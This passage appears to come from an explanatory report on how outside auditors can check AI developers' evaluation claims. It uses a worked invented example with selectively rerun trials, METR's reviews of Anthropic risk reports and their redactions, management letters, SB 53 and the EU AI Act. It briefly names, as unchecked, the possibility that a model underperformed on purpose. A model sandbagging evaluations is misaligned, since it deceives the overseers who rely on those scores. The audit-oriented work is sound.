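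The third finding is that ten of the 600 trials were rerun without a recorded reason. The harness log shows two attempts for each, with the second verdict replacing the first. Both attempts ran inside the same job, so the reruns weren't visible in the scheduler log. All ten first attempts succeeded, but only three of the second attempts did. If someone had picked the ten trials without regard to their results, the chance that all ten first attempts were successes would be about one in 100,000.

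Staff may have suspected a loophole, which would explain why they repeated only successes. But suppose the auditor reads the ten original transcripts and finds no loophole. Restoring the first verdicts gives 193 successes out of 600, or 32.2%. This correction changes the score less than the 19 missing trials could, but the finding is the most serious of the three because somebody appears to have chosen which trials to repeat after seeing the results. The auditor should find out who did it and check every evaluation that person worked on.

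Together, the second and third findings give a worst case of 212 out of 619, or 34.2%. It would now take 36 misgraded trials among the 407 failures to reach the threshold. Ruling that out requires a sample of 33 failures with none misgraded, so the 22 that the auditor has read are no longer enough.

### What to put in the report

Readers need to know what the auditor tested, how, and what it could not see. For the invented evaluation, the entries might be as follows:

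| Part of the report | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The full version that the developer confirmed, including the statement that no other trials belong in the count |
| Data tested | 600 item scores and transcripts; the scheduler log for March; the test set, harness and checkpoint hashes |
| Procedures | Recalculated the score; regraded every transcript; read 33 failures; reran each task twice |
| Exceptions | One rounding error; 19 trials with no transcript; ten reruns with no recorded reason |
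| Records refused | Computing bills for the testing period |
| Not checked | Runs on contractors' machines; whether the model underperformed on purpose |
| Developer's rights over the text | Could redact confidential details but not veto publication; removed two task names |

The auditor should say whether each refusal could have changed the conclusion. The two withheld task names hardly matter, but the withheld computing bills might have revealed a run on another cluster.

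If the larger sample shows no discrepancies, the auditor could conclude that the records it tested support a success rate below 40% for the named checkpoint, harness and test set. It should add that the records do not support the developer's statement that no other trials belong in the count. "The auditor verified the evaluation" would be wrong, because many people would take it to cover the missing trials.

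Financial auditors have standard forms for such cases. A qualified opinion accepts the accounts except for a stated problem, while an adverse opinion rejects them. An auditor that could not get enough evidence to judge issues a disclaimer, meaning that it gives no opinion. The conclusion above resembles a qualified opinion. If the developer had refused to hand over the scheduler log and most of the transcripts, the auditor should have given no opinion on the score, even if everything it saw was correct.

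A claim can be true even when the developer's evidence for it is poor, so a report should judge the claim and the evidence separately. METR did this when it reviewed Anthropic's argument, in a February 2026 risk report, that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied partly on a staff survey, and Anthropic's summary had counted one missing response as a negative one. This is the same kind of error as counting a crashed trial as a failure, and it matters more when the survey is small. METR also criticised the survey's sample size and wording. METR thought the report did not establish its conclusion, but agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own evaluations.

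METR published that review alongside a second one covering the changes it expected Anthropic to make, and recommended that people refer to the original. This is a good precedent. If a developer fixes an error that an auditor found, the published findings should still report the error.

METR's reviews also list the evidence behind them. In a review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on the same model, METR (2026) separated public evidence, such as the system card and its own measurements, from non-public evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists an internal review of the report, some results of internal monitoring, and the survey questions with details of follow-up. The word "some" is useful because readers might otherwise assume that METR saw all the monitoring results.

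### METR's statements of October and November 2026

Two METR publications on Anthropic, just over two weeks apart, show how differently a reader should treat an outside assessment depending on its scope.

The first concerned one section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state at the top that they worked only from the internal version of the report, and call their review relatively lightweight. METR had taken on the work before Anthropic announced employee-like access. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but redacted nothing. METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's check of the text, though it made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback to clarify the wording and improve some of the methodology.

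A reader can infer that the review gives METR's real opinion of Anthropic's argument. The review is not evidence that the underlying data are complete or accurate, because METR did not test them. If Anthropic had miscounted its transcripts, a reviewer who saw only the report could not have noticed unless the numbers contradicted each other. The veto matters even though Anthropic didn't use it, because readers might never learn that a vetoed review existed, whereas a redaction can leave a visible gap. An evaluation run that a developer decides not to publish can go unnoticed in the same way.

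The second publication, METR's assessment of 5 November, drew on far more information. METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what Anthropic provided, which includes training metrics, computing figures, benchmark scores for internal models, forecasts and staff interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

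Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are, but they can't check whether the hidden evidence supports the conclusion. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR acknowledged readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

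Redactions need not be this damaging. In its report on four companies earlier in the year, METR stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where it said otherwise. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the November assessment, describes every redaction that was important to its conclusions. In that review, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

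Despite its high access, METR did not test every figure. Brinsa reports that METR worked from records and interviews between 12 August and 29 October, that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither requested nor received access to run the unreleased models. METR could therefore analyse Anthropic's benchmark scores for those models but not reproduce them, so only the analysis can be treated as independent.

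The choice of models also affected the result. METR found in its main analysis that Anthropic's scores on a composite of many benchmarks had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Mowshowitz notes that the estimate had been about 1.7 before more recent internal models were added. METR's confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models. An outsider with access to only the public models would have had accurate scores for an incomplete list of models.

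Brinsa also describes a difference in wording between the two versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording matched the central estimate but left out how close that estimate was to two, so an auditor who sees both versions of a document should compare their wording as well as their numbers.

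The redactions have since become a political dispute in Britain. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for the full report. On 4 December, White (2026) refused on the company's behalf in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day in a letter with the same title, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December.

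Confidential disclosure is a sensible compromise because it would let a committee judge whether METR's conclusions follow from its evidence without publishing anything that would help a competitor. The committee still could not check Anthropic's scores, since the unredacted report is METR's account of the data rather than the data themselves.

### Signed statements from management

Near the end of a financial audit, the auditor asks senior managers to sign a letter confirming, among other things, that they have made all the financial records available and know of no unrecorded transactions. The PCAOB's standard on management representations, AS 2805, treats the letter as evidence but not as a substitute for the auditor's own tests.

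For the 31.0%, the person in charge of the evaluation and a senior executive could confirm in writing that:

- the run register includes every run of this evaluation on any checkpoint of the model, including runs by contractors;
- nobody changed the threshold, test set or verdicts after seeing a score, except as the change history records;
- they know of no result that would contradict the published claim.

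The developer's executives should date the letter when the auditor finishes its report, so that it covers anything they learned during the audit. Before signing, a careful executive will ask staff whether the letter's statements are true, and someone may then mention a run that the auditor hadn't found. The letter also makes it harder for the developer to later explain an omission as a misunderstanding.

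A letter from managers can't replace testing, because honest managers may be mistaken and managers who would supply false records would also sign a false letter. In July 2026, Anthropic believed that it had searched all the cyber evaluation runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Its managers could have signed a statement saying so in good faith, and the statement would have been wrong.

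If a statement by management conflicts with other evidence, AS 2805 requires the auditor to investigate and to consider whether it can still rely on management's other statements. The developer that wrongly said all 60 trials had crashed at launch gave the auditor reason to doubt the rest of its letter. If managers refuse to sign the letter, a financial auditor can't give an unqualified opinion and will ordinarily either give no opinion or resign.

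### What the law adds

Since 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has prohibited developers of the largest AI models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models or about how they manage it. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also may not make such statements about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

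The ban does not cover statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. The law therefore distinguishes error from concealment much as an auditor does. The rounding error would almost certainly be lawful. The ten reruns would be harder to defend as good faith, but the developer could argue that they weren't material, because the corrected score is still below 40%. The auditor's notes on who repeated the trials, and what that person had already seen, could become important evidence.

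SB 53 helps outside auditors, although it doesn't require an outside audit. If a developer redacts a document the law requires it to publish, it must describe the character of the redactions and the reasons for them as far as it safely can. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years, so an investigator could ask for the original long after publication.

The European Union's AI Act deals more directly with evaluation records. It requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them and to document their adversarial testing. These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Act gave the European Commission power to enforce them from 2 August 2026. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. One ground for a fine is supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" in response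 to a formal request.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can show that they comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed. Meta refused, though the Act still applies to it. In the code's chapter on safety and security, signatories promise to give the EU's AI Office all evaluation results relevant to understanding systemic risks, with a description of how they ran and scored each test. They must also keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations for at least ten years after a model goes on the market.

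The promise to report all relevant results goes further than most published claims, but the developer decides which results are relevant, and the code does not require a register of every run. Signatories must also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples without an error would show with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below 45%, and the developer draws the samples itself. The AI Office can ask for more, and to check the 31.0% figure it would need at least the 22 failures that the auditor started with.
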